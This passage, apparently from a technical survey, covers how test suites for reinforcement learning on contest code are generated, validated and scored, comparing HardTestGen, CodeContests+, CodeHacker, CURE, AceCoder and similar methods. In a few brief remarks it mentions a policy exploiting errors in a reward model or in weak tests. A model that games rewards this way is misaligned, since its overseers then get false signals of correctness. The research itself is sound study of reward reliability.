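A trainer who has a trusted reference solution needs only inputs, because running the solution on them gives the expected outputs. He et al. use a tree problem to show why random inputs are not enough. Every node except the root is connected to a parent by an edge with a length, and the task is to add up the distances from all the nodes to the root. An efficient program visits each node once and adds the length of its edge to the distance already computed for its parent. A slow program walks from each node up to the root, so its running time depends on the tree's depth.

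Random trees are too shallow to expose the slow program. If each new node attaches to a randomly chosen earlier node, a tree of 100,000 nodes has an average depth of about 11, and the program finishes in about 1.1 million steps. If the nodes form a single chain, the average depth is 50,000 and the program needs 5 billion steps, but a random generator would practically never produce a chain.

### HardTestGen step by step

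HardTestGen, a pipeline by He and colleagues, uses GPT-4o to write small inputs directly and to write programs that generate large ones. The prompt includes the problem and a correct solution.

1. It writes an input validator, a function that checks whether an input obeys the rules in the problem statement. The instructions single out anything the statement "guarantees", but allow the model to skip rules that would take too long to check.
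2. It writes about 10 inputs directly, each under 300 characters.
3. It writes a generator that returns a random input within the permitted ranges, and the pipeline runs it 20 times. Some rules call for care. In one problem, the input must be a set of sticks that cannot form a polygon, which is true only if the longest is at least as long as all the others together. Random lengths would almost never satisfy this, so the generator picks the longest stick first and divides a smaller total among the rest.
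4. If the answers fall into categories, such as "yes" and "no", the model instead writes a generator for each category, and the pipeline runs each one 10 times. Otherwise nearly every random input might have the answer "no".
5. The model describes some flawed programs, works out when each would fail or run out of time, and writes a generator for each such situation. These also run 10 times each.
6. The validator removes illegal inputs.
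7. Up to eight human solutions run on the remaining inputs. If two of them agree on more than 90% of the inputs, the pipeline keeps the agreed outputs as the expected ones.

A problem from the contest site AtCoder shows what the fifth step adds. The input is a row of squares with heights, and the program must find the longest walk to the right that never goes up. A program written by a 14-billion-parameter model tried every starting square. With 100,000 random heights, each walk soon ends at a higher square, so the program needs about 172,000 comparisons. It passed the inputs from the second and third steps, as well as TACO's tests. But when the heights steadily decrease, it needs about 5 billion comparisons, and it timed out on such an input.

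An input aimed at one mistake may also catch another. He et al. print the generators for a problem that asks how many multiplications by 2 or 3 turn n into m, with −1 if it is impossible. Suppose a program checks that m is a multiple of n and counts the factors of 2 and 3 in m/n, but does not check for other prime factors. For n = 1 and m = 5, it prints 0 instead of −1. The generator for impossible cases always picks an m that is not a multiple of n, so it misses this mistake. The inputs that the model wrote directly miss it too. But another generator, meant to expose slow programs, combines an n from 1 to 5 with an m of at least 400 million. Its 10 runs have a 99.8% chance of including an m that is a multiple of n, and m/n will then almost certainly have other prime factors.

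The pipeline produced tests for 82% of the 32,500 problems on which He and colleagues tried it. The resulting dataset, HardTests, has an average of 39 tests per problem. The main causes of failure were faulty reference solutions (6.6% of problems), disagreement that eliminated all the outputs (5.9%) and a lack of valid inputs (3.7%).

### Precision on hard problems

To measure the tests' quality, He and colleagues sampled 10 programs from each of three language models for 1,253 AtCoder and Codeforces problems. They then compared the tests' verdicts with the official ones. The table gives precision, the share of accepted programs that are correct, for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The difficulty levels come from Luogu, a Chinese practice site.

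| Tests | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACO | 96.41% | 75.96% | 53.81% | 17.83% |
| CodeContests | 92.60% | 63.86% | 39.30% | 10.81% |
| HardTests, direct inputs only | 88.28% | 44.42% | 29.02% | 7.97% |
| HardTests, with random or category generators | 94.97% | 53.18% | 62.80% | 47.73% |
| HardTests, all inputs | 95.17% | 94.95% | 70.83% | 55.88% |

On the hardest problems, most of the improvement comes from random generators, which can produce large inputs. Inputs aimed at flawed programs matter most at level 2. At the highest level, 44% of the programs that pass the full set are still wrong, and at level 3 the full set rejects about a quarter of the correct programs.

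The figures for the highest level probably depend on very few correct programs. The percentages would fit a sample of only 20 correct programs, of which HardTests accepts 19, and 15 wrong ones. For the Codeforces part, He et al. submitted half of the programs on which the datasets disagreed but only 5% of those on which the datasets agreed, and they describe no correction for this uneven sampling. The AtCoder part avoids this problem because it uses official tests, and HardTests still leads TACO there by 58.33% to 26.00%.

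HardTests' advantage over TACO depends on who wrote the programs. For GPT-4o's programs at the highest level, precision is 82.37% with HardTests and 63.31% with TACO, a gap of 19 points instead of 38. For human submissions, the gap is only 2 points, and averaged over all levels TACO is slightly ahead (81.47% to 79.08%), although it rejects many more correct programs. He and colleagues attribute the pattern to slow programs. Of the models' wrong programs, 30.0% exceed the time limit, compared with 14.9% of the humans'. Tests with large inputs therefore help most when the policy often writes correct but slow code. Since precision also rises with the share of correct programs, the gap would narrow somewhat even if the tests rejected each group's mistakes equally well.

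### Keeping the inputs legal

An input that violates a problem's constraints can make a correct program fail. For example, a problem may involve ordering jobs that depend on one another, with a guarantee that the dependencies contain no cycles. If a test input contains a cycle, no valid order exists, and a correct program may crash or never finish.

Wang and colleagues found that illegal inputs were common in CodeContests. Only 67.1% of its 1.18 million generated tests passed their validators. They then checked the tests against 1.72 million human submissions to 10,166 problems. On more than 4,000 of those problems, the tests rejected at least 90% of the correct submissions. The two main causes were illegal inputs and the lack of special judges. A policy trained with these tests would rarely be rewarded for solving one of those 4,000 problems.

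CodeContests+ divides the work between two agents. The generator agent writes a program with adjustable settings and about 20 commands that run it with different sizes and patterns. For a problem about a garden of up to 200 squares, the settings include the dimensions, the number of buildings, and whether the buildings occupy the corners, a line or a block. The validator agent writes a program that checks inputs against every rule and reports which one an input breaks. The generator agent uses these reports to revise its program until all the inputs pass. Repeating the commands with new random seeds raises the average number of tests per problem from 25 to as many as 98.

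Whether test inputs were legal mattered more than how many there were. The smallest version of CodeContests+ had about a quarter as many tests as CodeContests, but over 80% more problems with both a true positive rate and a true negative rate of at least 90%. The largest version had nearly twice as many such problems as CodeContests.

The validators can be wrong too. Wang and colleagues check both the validators and their special judges on the problem statement's samples, so a validator that overlooks a rule can still pass. They print the validator for the map-coloring problem, in which countries must not overlap. It checks for a corner of one country strictly inside another and for borders that cross. Two identical countries have neither, so the validator would accept a map that lists the same country twice.

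Correct programs could then give different answers. One that checks for any shared border would count the copies as neighbors. Another might rely on the rule that every country's corners are listed in counterclockwise order, which means that real neighbors trace their common border in opposite directions. It would not count the copies as neighbors, because they trace the border in the same direction.

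In Klear-CodeTest, Fu and colleagues check test inputs by running two reference solutions instead of using a validator. A model writes generators for 80 regular inputs and 20 corner cases per problem, and the pipeline keeps an input if both solutions give equivalent outputs within the time and memory limits. If too many inputs fail, the model revises the generator, up to three times. The resulting dataset has 27,965 problems with an average of 86 tests each.

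Agreement between reference solutions does not show that an input is legal. Suppose a problem promises at most 1,000 numbers and a generator produces 5,000. Two reference solutions may handle the longer list and agree, but a correct rollout that reserves memory for exactly 1,000 numbers may crash. A legal input can also cause disagreement. If one of two reference solutions for the largest-number problem starts from 0, like program B, the two will disagree on every all-negative list, and the pipeline will discard exactly the inputs that expose program B. If both start from 0, the pipeline will store 0 as the expected answer for these lists, and correct programs will fail. HardTestGen's agreement step has the same weaknesses, though its validator removes many illegal inputs first.

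Comparing two outputs also requires a working checker. Fu and colleagues' first prompt produced a usable checker for 334 of 700 problems that needed a special judge. A second prompt to review and repair the checkers raised the total to 426, leaving 39% of the problems without a reliable one.

### Attacking particular submissions

HardTestGen and CodeContests+ prompt a model to anticipate mistakes programmers might make. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin et al., 2026) instead gives an agent a specific wrong program and has it look for an input that makes the program fail. The idea comes from Codeforces, where contestants can "hack" one another's solutions. The targets are submissions that pass the CodeContests+ tests but were officially judged wrong. An attack succeeds if the input is legal, the reference solution handles it, and the target fails.

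Before any attack, the agent tries to fool the validator and the checker. It invents illegal inputs that the validator might accept and legal but unusual ones that it might reject, and does the same with outputs for the checker. Each success leads to a repair of the validator or checker. People had to step in for fewer than 5% of cases, mostly hard problems where checking requires a difficult algorithm.

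The agent then studies the target program. It can run the program on small inputs to test a suspicion, and it can calculate, for example, whether an intermediate value will overflow a 64-bit integer. Once it has a plan, it writes a generator for the full-sized input. Some programs compare texts by hash, a short number computed from each text. For these, a special module searches for two different texts with the same hash. Only about 0.4% of the submissions used such hashes, but the module broke all of them.

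Finding such inputs requires a lot of reasoning. DeepSeek V3.2 broke 64.8% of the targets with its reasoning mode on and 23.8% with it off. GPT-5-Mini's success rate fell from 51.4% to 46.6% without the feedback loop that lets the agent correct a failed attempt.

### Separating near-correct programs

Official verdicts on wrong submissions are rare outside contest sites. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, have a language model write the faulty programs instead. Their method, RobustTests, keeps a program only if it passes some of the existing tests and fails others. If several programs pass and fail exactly the same tests, it keeps only one.

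A model then sees batches of these programs and writes tests that should break at least one. A validator removes illegal inputs, and the reference solution recomputes the outputs. The method also discards any test that no faulty program fails. The last step groups similar tests. In the largest-number problem, for example, four inputs might have these results:

| Input | Program B (starts from 0) | Program C (crashes on one number) | Program D (compares every pair) |
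|---|---|---|---|
| [7] | pass | fail | pass |
| [5] | pass | fail | pass |
| [−5, −2] | fail | pass | pass |
| 200,000 positive numbers | pass | pass | fail |

The lists [7] and [5] have identical rows, so one of them is redundant for these programs. Zhang and colleagues treat each row as a string of zeros and ones and cluster the rows by distance. The squared distance between two rows is the number of faulty programs on which the two tests give different results. They then take tests from each cluster in turn to build a suite of about 200 tests per problem that covers many kinds of failure.

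The pool of faulty programs omits any wrong program that passes every existing test, because the filter treats it as correct. If the old tests include no all-negative list, program B never enters the pool, although it is the kind of program that would earn a false reward. A new test may still catch it by chance. Shi and colleagues' agent specifically targets these programs, but it needs an outside verdict on correctness to recognize them.

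### Validity, strength and cost

Shi and colleagues compared several test suites on 2,000 problems. They used their repaired validators to identify invalid inputs, which they removed before measuring the share of correct submissions each suite accepted (TPR) and the share of wrong ones it rejected (TNR). The TPR and TNR columns give the rate for ordinary problems first, then the rate for problems that need a special judge.

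| Tests | Valid inputs | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 71.41% | 98.96% / 84.73% | 76.33% / 77.69% |
| TACO | 81.84% | 96.46% / 82.67% | 83.70% / 85.48% |
| HardTests | 97.32% | 98.33% / 86.56% | 79.25% / 75.37% |
| CodeContests+ | 99.66% | 96.02% / 96.62% | 85.72% / 84.04% |
| CodeContests+ with CodeHacker's inputs | 100% | 95.86% / 96.38% | 96.31% / 96.05% |

Methods with validators score much higher in the validity column. The column's figure for CodeContests is also fairly close to Wang and colleagues' own estimate of 67.1%. The 100% in the last row is weak evidence, because the same validators screened the inputs and measured their validity. With illegal inputs removed, even CodeContests accepts 99% of correct submissions to ordinary problems, which suggests that illegal inputs caused most of its false negatives on those problems.

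HardTests rejects fewer wrong submissions than TACO, which fits He and colleagues' result on human programs. This is a reason not to assume that either suite is better for every source of programs.

The rise in TNR from about 85% to 96% is probably larger than it would be for new programs, because the agent attacked submissions that CodeContests+ had wrongly accepted, and the comparison scores submissions to the same problems. *AetherCode*'s perfect rates have much the same limitation. Shi and colleagues interpret the slight fall in TPR as proof of hidden bugs in accepted submissions, but it could equally mean that a few of the new tests are wrong.

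Fu and colleagues label a program correct if it passes a pool of tests that includes their own, so the TPR of 91.4% and TNR of 87.8% they report for their tests are hard to compare with the other figures. Every correct program should pass their tests under this labeling, giving a TPR of 100%, so the shortfall must have another cause, such as time limits that gave different results on different runs.

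The methods also differ in what they need and how many tests they leave to run:

| Method | Screening of inputs | Target of the hard inputs | Other material required | Tests per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardTestGen | Validator, then agreement | Flawed programs that a model imagines | Reference solutions that agree | 39 |
| CodeContests+ | Validator with feedback | Mistakes that a model expects | A reference solution | 25 to 98 |
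| Klear-CodeTest | Agreement | Slow programs and boundary values | Two reference solutions | 86 |
| CodeHacker | Validator repaired after attacks | Submissions that earlier tests wrongly accept | A reference solution and labeled submissions | Adds to an existing suite |
| RobustTests | Validator | Faulty programs that a model writes | A reference solution and earlier tests | About 200 |

HardTestGen cost an average of $0.23 per problem in GPT-4o fees, or about $7,500 for all 32,500 problems. An agent that attacks submissions one at a time, with several attempts each, is likely to cost more. In tests on 500 AtCoder problems, using newer models could raise HardTestGen's precision. At the highest difficulty level, precision was 84.18% with GPT-4o and 93.21% with Claude 4 Sonnet.

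The tests have to be run again for every rollout. He and colleagues stop testing a program as soon as it fails a test, and they used an average of 5.1 seconds of processor time per program. At that rate, a thousand programs would take 85 minutes on one core or less than a minute on a hundred. Large inputs can also push a correct program over the time limit. In one problem about a tree of up to 100,000 nodes, HardTestGen's tests rejected three slow programs but also the one correct program.

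### Training results

The four comparisons below report pass@1 on LiveCodeBench, but on different sets of its problems. The third row separates easy, medium and hard problems, and the last row omits RobustTests' graded reward.

| Stronger tests vs. weaker tests | Model | Weaker tests | Stronger tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| HardTests vs. TACO | Qwen3-4B | 36.95% | 39.42% |
| Klear-CodeTest vs. TACO | Qwen3-4B | 57.3% | 59.1% |
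| CodeContests+ vs. CodeContests | Qwen2.5-32B | 95.8 / 78.6 / 32.9% | 96.5 / 81.2 / 34.0% |
| RobustTests vs. CodeContests+ | Qwen3-32B | 65.41% | 67.84% |

The stronger tests gave better results in all four comparisons, by roughly 1 to 3 points. This is some evidence of a benefit, since four separate groups ran the experiments. But each group was testing its own method, and none reported repeated training runs. Plesner and colleagues did repeat runs, and their uncertainty about small effects was several points wide.

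The result from He and colleagues is especially uncertain. They trained Qwen3-4B on about 5,000 problems with a binary reward, once with HardTests and once with TACO's tests, and evaluated both models on 105 problems. Before training, pass@1 was 38.48%. Training with HardTests raised it by the equivalent of about one problem, while training with TACO's tests lowered it by between one and two. Pass@10 differed more, at 64.76% with HardTests, 57.14% with TACO and 56.19% before training. HardTests' lead of eight problems over TACO would be surprising if the tests made no difference, but it comes from a single pair of models.

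Another experiment in the same study shows how much such scores can vary for no obvious reason. He et al. fine-tuned the same model separately on three sets of its own answers to 4,989 problems, with one answer per problem in each set. Training on answers that passed HardTests gave a pass@1 of 36.00%, and training on answers that failed gave 34.00%. A random mixture gave 32.75%, though it should probably have scored between the two. All three scores were below the model's original 38.48%.

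Fu and colleagues found that training with TACO's tests raised Qwen3-4B's score from 54.1% to 57.3%, whereas He and colleagues found that training with them hurt performance. The two studies used different problems, training algorithms and evaluations. Fu and colleagues also filtered the training problems separately for each set of tests, so their two policies may have trained on different problems, which could explain some of the 1.8-point difference between the policies.

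The most likely explanation for the gain from CodeContests+ is that more problems became usable. The old tests rejected almost every correct submission on about 40% of the problems that Wang and colleagues examined. If training included such problems, their groups almost never provided a learning signal, and repairing the tests would make the problems useful for training. The gain therefore supports removing faulty tests, but it is weaker evidence that catching a few more wrong programs improves a policy.

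The comparison in RobustTests is the most informative because it includes several methods with the same model and about 3,300 problems. RobustTests reached 68.39% with its graded reward, which is 1.1 for passing every test, −0.1 for passing none, and otherwise a tenth of the fraction passed. (The printed formula gives 1.1 when the number of passed tests is 1, but "number" here must mean the fraction.) Without the graded reward, it scored 67.84%, so the tests account for most of its lead over CodeContests+.

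Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the test pipeline, still without the graded reward:

| Version | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|
| New tests and selection by cluster | 67.84% |
| Selection only, no new tests | 66.91% |
| New tests only, no selection | 66.82% |
| Neither (CodeContests+) | 65.41% |

The 1.5-point gain in the second row is puzzling. Under a binary reward, a subset of the existing tests cannot be stricter than the full suite, because any program that passes the full suite also passes the subset. The gain would have to come from dropping faulty tests, choosing from a larger pool than the baseline used, or chance.

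The scores of the other methods in the study do not clearly follow test quality. Tests that a model wrote directly led to a score of 65.75%, slightly above CodeContests+ at 65.41% and Zhang and colleagues' reimplementation of HardTests at 65.25%, even though direct inputs had by far the lowest precision in He and colleagues' measurements. This may be partly because the training problems were chosen so that the untrained model already solved them in 20% to 90% of attempts. At those success rates, most accepted programs are correct even with fairly weak tests, so there are few wrongly accepted programs for better tests to reject.

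The MBPP experiment in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* also found almost no difference, but its small models learned little with either set of tests, and slow code rarely fails on its short problems. A larger effect on contest problems is therefore still plausible. It would be easiest to see on problems that the policy solves only occasionally, where weak tests do the most harm.

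## Tests written without a trusted solution

When a language model invents a problem, no trusted solution exists to compute the expected outputs, so the trainer must get them another way. In *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation*, Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026) discuss a contest problem that shows how this can go wrong. Lanterns stand at given positions along a street, and the program must find the smallest radius of light that covers the whole street. If the street runs from 0 to 10 and the lanterns stand at 8 and 9, the answer is 8, because the lantern at 8 must light the street back to 0.

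### Ways to supply the answers

The simplest way to get a test's expected output without a trusted solution is to have a model predict it from the problem statement. This is harder than predicting what a given program will print. To build training data, Tang and colleagues had QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, make 20,000 predictions of each kind. They kept the correct ones, which were 14,946 (75%) from problem statements and 17,243 (86%) from programs. At 75% accuracy per test, a suite of ten tests would be entirely correct about 6% of the time if errors were independent.

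In voting, the trainer runs several candidate solutions on an input and stores the most common output as the expected answer. *rStar-Coder* screens its invented problems in much the same way. The input can be large because programs do the calculation, but the most common output may be wrong.

A third approach looks for agreement between programs and tests. *ACECODER* (Zeng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes several such methods, including CodeT (2022), in which the same model writes both the programs and the tests, and the system selects the program most consistent with the other samples. The hope is that correct programs and tests will agree, while mistakes will differ from one another.

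The tester can also check a property of the output, as in the sorting example. For the lanterns, a checker could confirm that the radius lights the whole street and that a slightly smaller radius does not.

### When a shared mistake wins the vote

Tang and colleagues found that programs for the lantern problem often measured the gaps between lanterns and the gap at the far end, but forgot the one at the start. Such a program prints 1 for lanterns at 8 and 9. Suppose that ten rollouts in a group of sixteen make this mistake, and the trainer uses the group's most common output as the expected answer:

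| Program | Number | Output | Advantage with the true answer | Advantage with the voted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgets the start of the street | 10 | 1 | −0.58 | +0.77 |
| Correct | 4 | 8 | +1.73 | −1.29 |
| Crashes | 2 | none | −0.58 | −1.29 |

The vote gives correct programs the same penalty as programs that crash. The true positive rate is 0 and the false positive rate is 10/12, so J is −0.83. Rad and colleagues' model predicts that wrong programs displace correct ones when J is negative.

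An easier input would do less damage. With lanterns at 1, 5 and 9, both the correct and the forgetful programs print 2, so both pass and J is +0.17. The harder input would expose the mistake if the trainer had a trusted solution, but it reverses the reward when a vote decides the expected output.

Requiring 90% agreement would remove this input, because the winning answer has only 10 of 16 votes. But programs can agree on a wrong answer, just as reference solutions can. If fifteen of the sixteen programs made the mistake, the trainer would still store the wrong answer.

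### The circularity argument

The lantern example illustrates a general worry about tests written without a trusted solution. A model that writes the tests may make some of the same mistakes as the policy, and training would then reward those mistakes.

The first premise is true by definition, but the two models need not be the same or equally capable. Writing a test can also be easier than solving the problem, as Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*. A model might work out the correct answer for lanterns at 8 and 9 and still write a general program that leaves out the start of the street. Their system, CURE, trains one model to write both programs and tests.

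The second premise is partly true. A wrong program passes a wrong test only if both have the same wrong answer. Independent mistakes rarely coincide when the answer can be any number, but two wrong answers to a yes/no question are always the same. The CURE experiments measured this overlap indirectly. With a 14-billion-parameter model, wrong programs passed wrong tests 9.1% of the time under the full method and 14.7% under a simpler reward for the tester. Most mistakes were therefore not shared on average, though nearly all of them may have been on some problems.

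Whether training favors the shared mistakes depends on how often correct programs pass by comparison. Let $p_u$ be the share of generated tests that are right, $p_{01}$ the chance that a wrong program passes a right test, and $p_{00}$ the chance that it passes a wrong one. A correct program passes a random test with probability $p_u$, and a wrong one with probability $p_u p_{01} + (1-p_u)p_{00}$. The difference is

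$$\mu = p_u(1-p_{01}) - (1-p_u)\,p_{00}$$

which is Youden's J for a single generated test. Wang and colleagues prove that if μ is positive, the chance that a correct program passes more tests than a wrong one approaches 1 as the number of tests grows. They measured $p_{01}$ at 36.5% and $p_{00}$ at 9.1%. At those rates, μ is positive as long as more than about 13% of the tests are right.

However, the proof assumes that the tests' errors are independent. If the tester misreads a problem, all its tests may be wrong in the same way, and writing more will not help. Wang and colleagues warn that the method can fail on ambiguous problems, on problems with only two possible outputs, and when test accuracy is low.

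The proof also concerns the number of tests passed, so it does not cover a binary reward, under which a single wrong test can make every correct program fail. If each of 16 tests has a 95% chance of being right, 56% of suites contain at least one wrong test.

### AceCoder

Zeng and colleagues used predicted outputs on a large scale, starting with 124,006 Python questions from three existing datasets. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each question in the style of LeetCode and proposed about 20 tests with expected outputs. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a stronger coding model, then wrote one program per question. The researchers deleted every test that this program failed and dropped any question with fewer than five remaining tests. This left 87,149 questions with an average of 16 tests each.

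This filter keeps a test only if two models agree on its answer. When the stronger model's program is wrong, the filter removes correct tests and keeps any that contain the same mistake. Zeng and colleagues argue that the remaining tests are consistent and point to the same implicit program, but that program may still be wrong.

The researchers used the tests to train a reward model, which reads a question and a program and gives the program a score without running it. They sampled 16 programs per question from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct and paired better ones with worse ones. The better program had to pass more than 80% of the tests and lead the other by more than 40 percentage points. They excluded programs that passed no tests, because a trivial fault such as a missing package can cause that. Training on about 300,000 pairs then maximized

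$$\log \sigma\big(R(\text{better}) - R(\text{worse})\big)$$

where R is the score and σ converts a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The 80% rule also makes the method tolerant of a few bad tests. A correct program that fails two faulty tests out of sixteen still counts as a good one.

Zeng and colleagues evaluated the reward models with best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N programs and the reward model picks one. The table shows averages over nine benchmark scores. The single answer comes from always choosing the most likely token, and the last column shows the score a perfect chooser would achieve.

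| Model that writes the programs | Single answer | Best of 64, 7B reward model | Best of 64, 32B reward model | Best of 64, perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 24.8 | 38.6 | 41.7 | 60.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 40.9 | 49.3 | 49.8 | 72.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 55.2 | 57.8 | 59.2 | 78.9 |

Filtering the tests helped somewhat. When choosing among 16 programs, a reward model trained on filtered tests beat one trained on unfiltered tests by 2.5 points for Llama and 1.0 point for Qwen.

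Zeng and colleagues then tried reinforcement learning on the hardest quarter of the questions, with either the 7B reward model's score or a binary reward from the tests:

| Starting model | Before training | Trained on the reward model | Trained on the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 49.6 | 51.5 | 50.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base | 44.4 | 49.1 | 52.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 55.2 | 55.3 | 55.9 |

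They describe the improvement from reinforcement learning as "less prominent" than the one from best-of-N sampling. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, choosing among 64 programs with the 7B reward model added 2.6 points, while reinforcement learning added 0.1 or 0.7. The comparison is uneven because best-of-N sampling generates 64 programs for every question, while the trained policy generates only one.

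The base model gained the most from the tests. Its score on HumanEval+ (the EvalPlus version of HumanEval) rose 25 points after only 80 steps, but its LiveCodeBench score did not improve. The instruction-tuned version of the same model already scored 86.0% on HumanEval+, compared with 78.0% for the base model after this training, so ordinary fine-tuning might also have produced much of the gain. The reward model did worse than the tests here, and Zeng and colleagues suggest this is because the policy may have exploited it. They did not train a policy with trusted tests on the same questions, so it is unknown how much errors in the generated tests hurt training.

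### Training the coder and tester together

CURE trains the tester as well as the coder. For each problem, one model writes 16 programs and 16 tests, and the trainer runs every program on all the generated tests and on some ground-truth tests. A program's reward is the number of ground-truth tests it passes. Programs that pass all of them count as correct, and the rest as wrong. The reward for a generated test is then

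$$R = \begin{cases} \text{number of wrong programs that fail it} & \text{if every correct program passes} \\ -\,\text{number of wrong programs that pass it} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

CURE needs trusted tests but no reference solution. If a group has six correct programs and ten wrong ones, CURE gives +7 to a test that accepts all six correct programs and rejects seven of the wrong ones. A test that rejects a correct program and accepts two wrong ones gets −2. A test that every program passes gets 0, so there is no incentive to write trivial tests.

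Training on 4,500 contest problems raised the accuracy of the tests written by the 14-billion-parameter model from 27.8% to 73.3% on LiveBench, a general benchmark that includes coding problems. The share of problems the model solved in one attempt rose from 36.4% to 47.5%. Training also raised its score from 51.7% to 60.2% when it chose among 16 of its own programs by running 16 of its own tests.

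Wang and colleagues then trained another policy, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using generated tests instead of ground-truth ones. The tests came from a 4-billion-parameter tester that they had already trained with CURE. After 150 steps, program accuracy, test accuracy and best-of-16 accuracy had improved about as much as they did with ground-truth tests.

This is encouraging evidence for generated tests, but the process still depended on trusted data, because the tester was trained using ground-truth tests. The tester was also a reasoning model that, despite being smaller, solved 74.9% of LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 33.5% for the 14-billion-parameter policy before training. The experiment therefore shows that tests from a strong model can improve a weaker coder. A model trained only with its own tests would face the circularity problem more directly.

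### Testers that read the program

Tang and colleagues object that CURE's tester never sees the program it is testing. In the lantern problem, a tester that noticed that the program never used the first lantern's position could write a test with all the lanterns at the far end. Their system, FixAudit, trains one model in two roles, an Auditor that reads a program and writes tests to break it, and a Fixer that repairs it. During training, the Auditor gets no reward unless its expected output matches a reference solution's.

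Even after this training, many of the Auditor's answers were wrong. Tang and colleagues checked its tests wherever a reference solution was available:

| | APPS | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|
| Tests checked | 1,039 | 541 |
| Wrong expected output | 254 (24.4%) | 158 (29.2%) |
| Right, and exposes a bug | 134 | 173 |
| Right, but the program passes | 651 | 210 |

When a program fails one of these tests, the test may well be wrong. If programs failed every test whose expected answer is wrong, 65% of the failures on APPS and 48% on CodeContests would be false alarms. FixAudit therefore treats a failed test as a hint and rewards the Fixer only for its results on trusted hidden tests. Requiring the Fixer to pass the Auditor's test lowered average pass@1 on four benchmarks from 34.7% to 31.1%. Hiding the program from the Auditor lowered it to 30.0%.

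Liu and colleagues' HarnessLLM also reads the program, but writes code to generate the inputs and check the outputs. The checking code can compare an output with a stored answer, run a slow but simple solution, or test a property. A slow solution to the lantern problem could try each radius in turn and check the whole street for dark spots. This follows the problem statement more directly than the usual shortcut of measuring gaps, so it may be less likely to repeat the policy's mistake.

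Training uses a known buggy program and a ground-truth program. The tester gets a reward of 1 if the ground-truth program passes and the buggy one fails. It gets 0.1 if the verdict is wrong but its inputs are valid and at least one makes the two programs give different outputs. Otherwise it gets 0. After training, the tester no longer needs the ground-truth program.

The next table compares this approach with predicted outputs, using two versions of Qwen3-4B trained with the same reward. Each figure is the percentage of attempts that correctly exposed a bug.

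| Buggy programs | Predicted outputs | Checking code |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, from a model seen in training | 65.1% | 69.9% |
| Codeforces, from a model seen in training | 72.2% | 74.4% |
| LiveCodeBench, from a stronger, unseen model | 33.3% | 37.2% |
| Codeforces, from a stronger, unseen model | 32.4% | 37.9% |

On the last set, the trained tester found an input that triggered the bug in 67.3% of attempts, but also judged the output correctly in only 37.9%. Most of the remaining difficulty was therefore in judging the output. The advantage of writing checking code over predicting outputs depended on training. On Codeforces programs written by the model seen in training, an untrained Qwen3-32B found 54.8% of the bugs by writing checking code and 67.1% by predicting outputs.

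Adding more predicted outputs made that tester worse, because each one could be wrong and a single error would invalidate the suite. Code that checks outputs avoids this by applying the same checker to every new input, although a faulty checker can invalidate every test. On harder problems, where prediction is least reliable, the tester wrote fewer reference solutions and stored more predicted outputs.

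### Crediting individual tests

*Ockhamareto* (Huang, Harman and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness: a single reward for a whole suite does not show which tests are useful. The tester sees a function's reference implementation and is scored against it, so the method suits code that the trainer already trusts. Each suite's basic reward is 0.2 times the share of its tests that the reference passes plus 0.8 times the share of mutants that it catches. A suite also earns a bonus if no other suite in its group at least matches it on both this score and the number of tests while beating it on one of them.

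The method then credits each test for the mutants that it is the first to catch, so a test that repeats an earlier one gets no credit, even if it catches many mutants. Suppose three tests are the first to catch 40, 2 and 0 mutants out of 100. Their scores are 0.40, 0.02 and 0, with an average of 0.14. Subtracting the average gives +0.26, −0.12 and −0.14. The method halves these values and adds each result to the advantage of every token in the corresponding test. The update therefore favors the first test over the other two in the same answer.

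On a benchmark of Python functions, Huang and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter tester caught 49.9% of mutants with an average of 2.6 tests. MIST-RL, the strongest earlier method they compared, caught 31.3% with an average of 4.7. On CodeContests, the new method also rejected more of the wrong human submissions, 44.6% compared with 32.4% for MIST-RL. But even when the tester was shown the implementation, only 61.5% of its CodeContests tests passed on the reference solution, and a trainer without that reference could not tell which tests to discard.

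### Predicting results without running code

Running tests on mutants is slow, so Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues trained models to predict the results (*RM -RF*, 2026). The model reads a source file, its existing tests and a proposed new test, and predicts whether the new test will run successfully, cover new lines and catch additional mutants. A 22-billion-parameter version processed all the samples in under three hours, whereas building and running the projects took several days.

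The predictions were only moderately accurate. The best model, with 7 billion parameters, had an average F1 score of 0.69 on the validation data. (F1 combines precision with the share of true cases found, and a perfect score is 1.) On newer projects with tests from other language models, most of its scores were between 0.54 and 0.60.

Averages can make the predictions look more accurate than they are. Bruches and colleagues used the model to estimate what share of GPT-5's tests were useful, meaning that they ran correctly and either covered new lines or caught more mutants. The overall estimate of 33% was close to the true 36% because errors for individual languages largely canceled out. The model predicted 41% for Go, where the true share was 67%, and 27% for Java, where the true share was 7%. A training reward based on these predictions would accept many useless Java tests and reject many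 useful Go tests.

Bruches and colleagues have not tried the model as a reward in reinforcement learning, where the policy would also be rewarded for exploiting the model's errors. Plesner and colleagues' experiment with a small model judge shows this risk.

Teaching a model to predict execution may be safer than basing rewards on such predictions. Before reinforcement learning, Tang and colleagues trained FixAudit's model to predict program outputs and to derive correct outputs from problem statements. Without that stage, its average pass@1 fell from 34.7% to 27.6%. The rewards in reinforcement learning still came from running the code.

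## Binary rewards and partial credit

Once the tests have run, the trainer has a list of passes and failures for each program and must turn it into one number. Let $s_k$ be 1 if the program passes test $k$ and 0 if it fails, with $K$ tests in all. The binary reward is 1 if every $s_k$ is 1 and 0 otherwise. The pass-rate reward is the fraction of tests passed:

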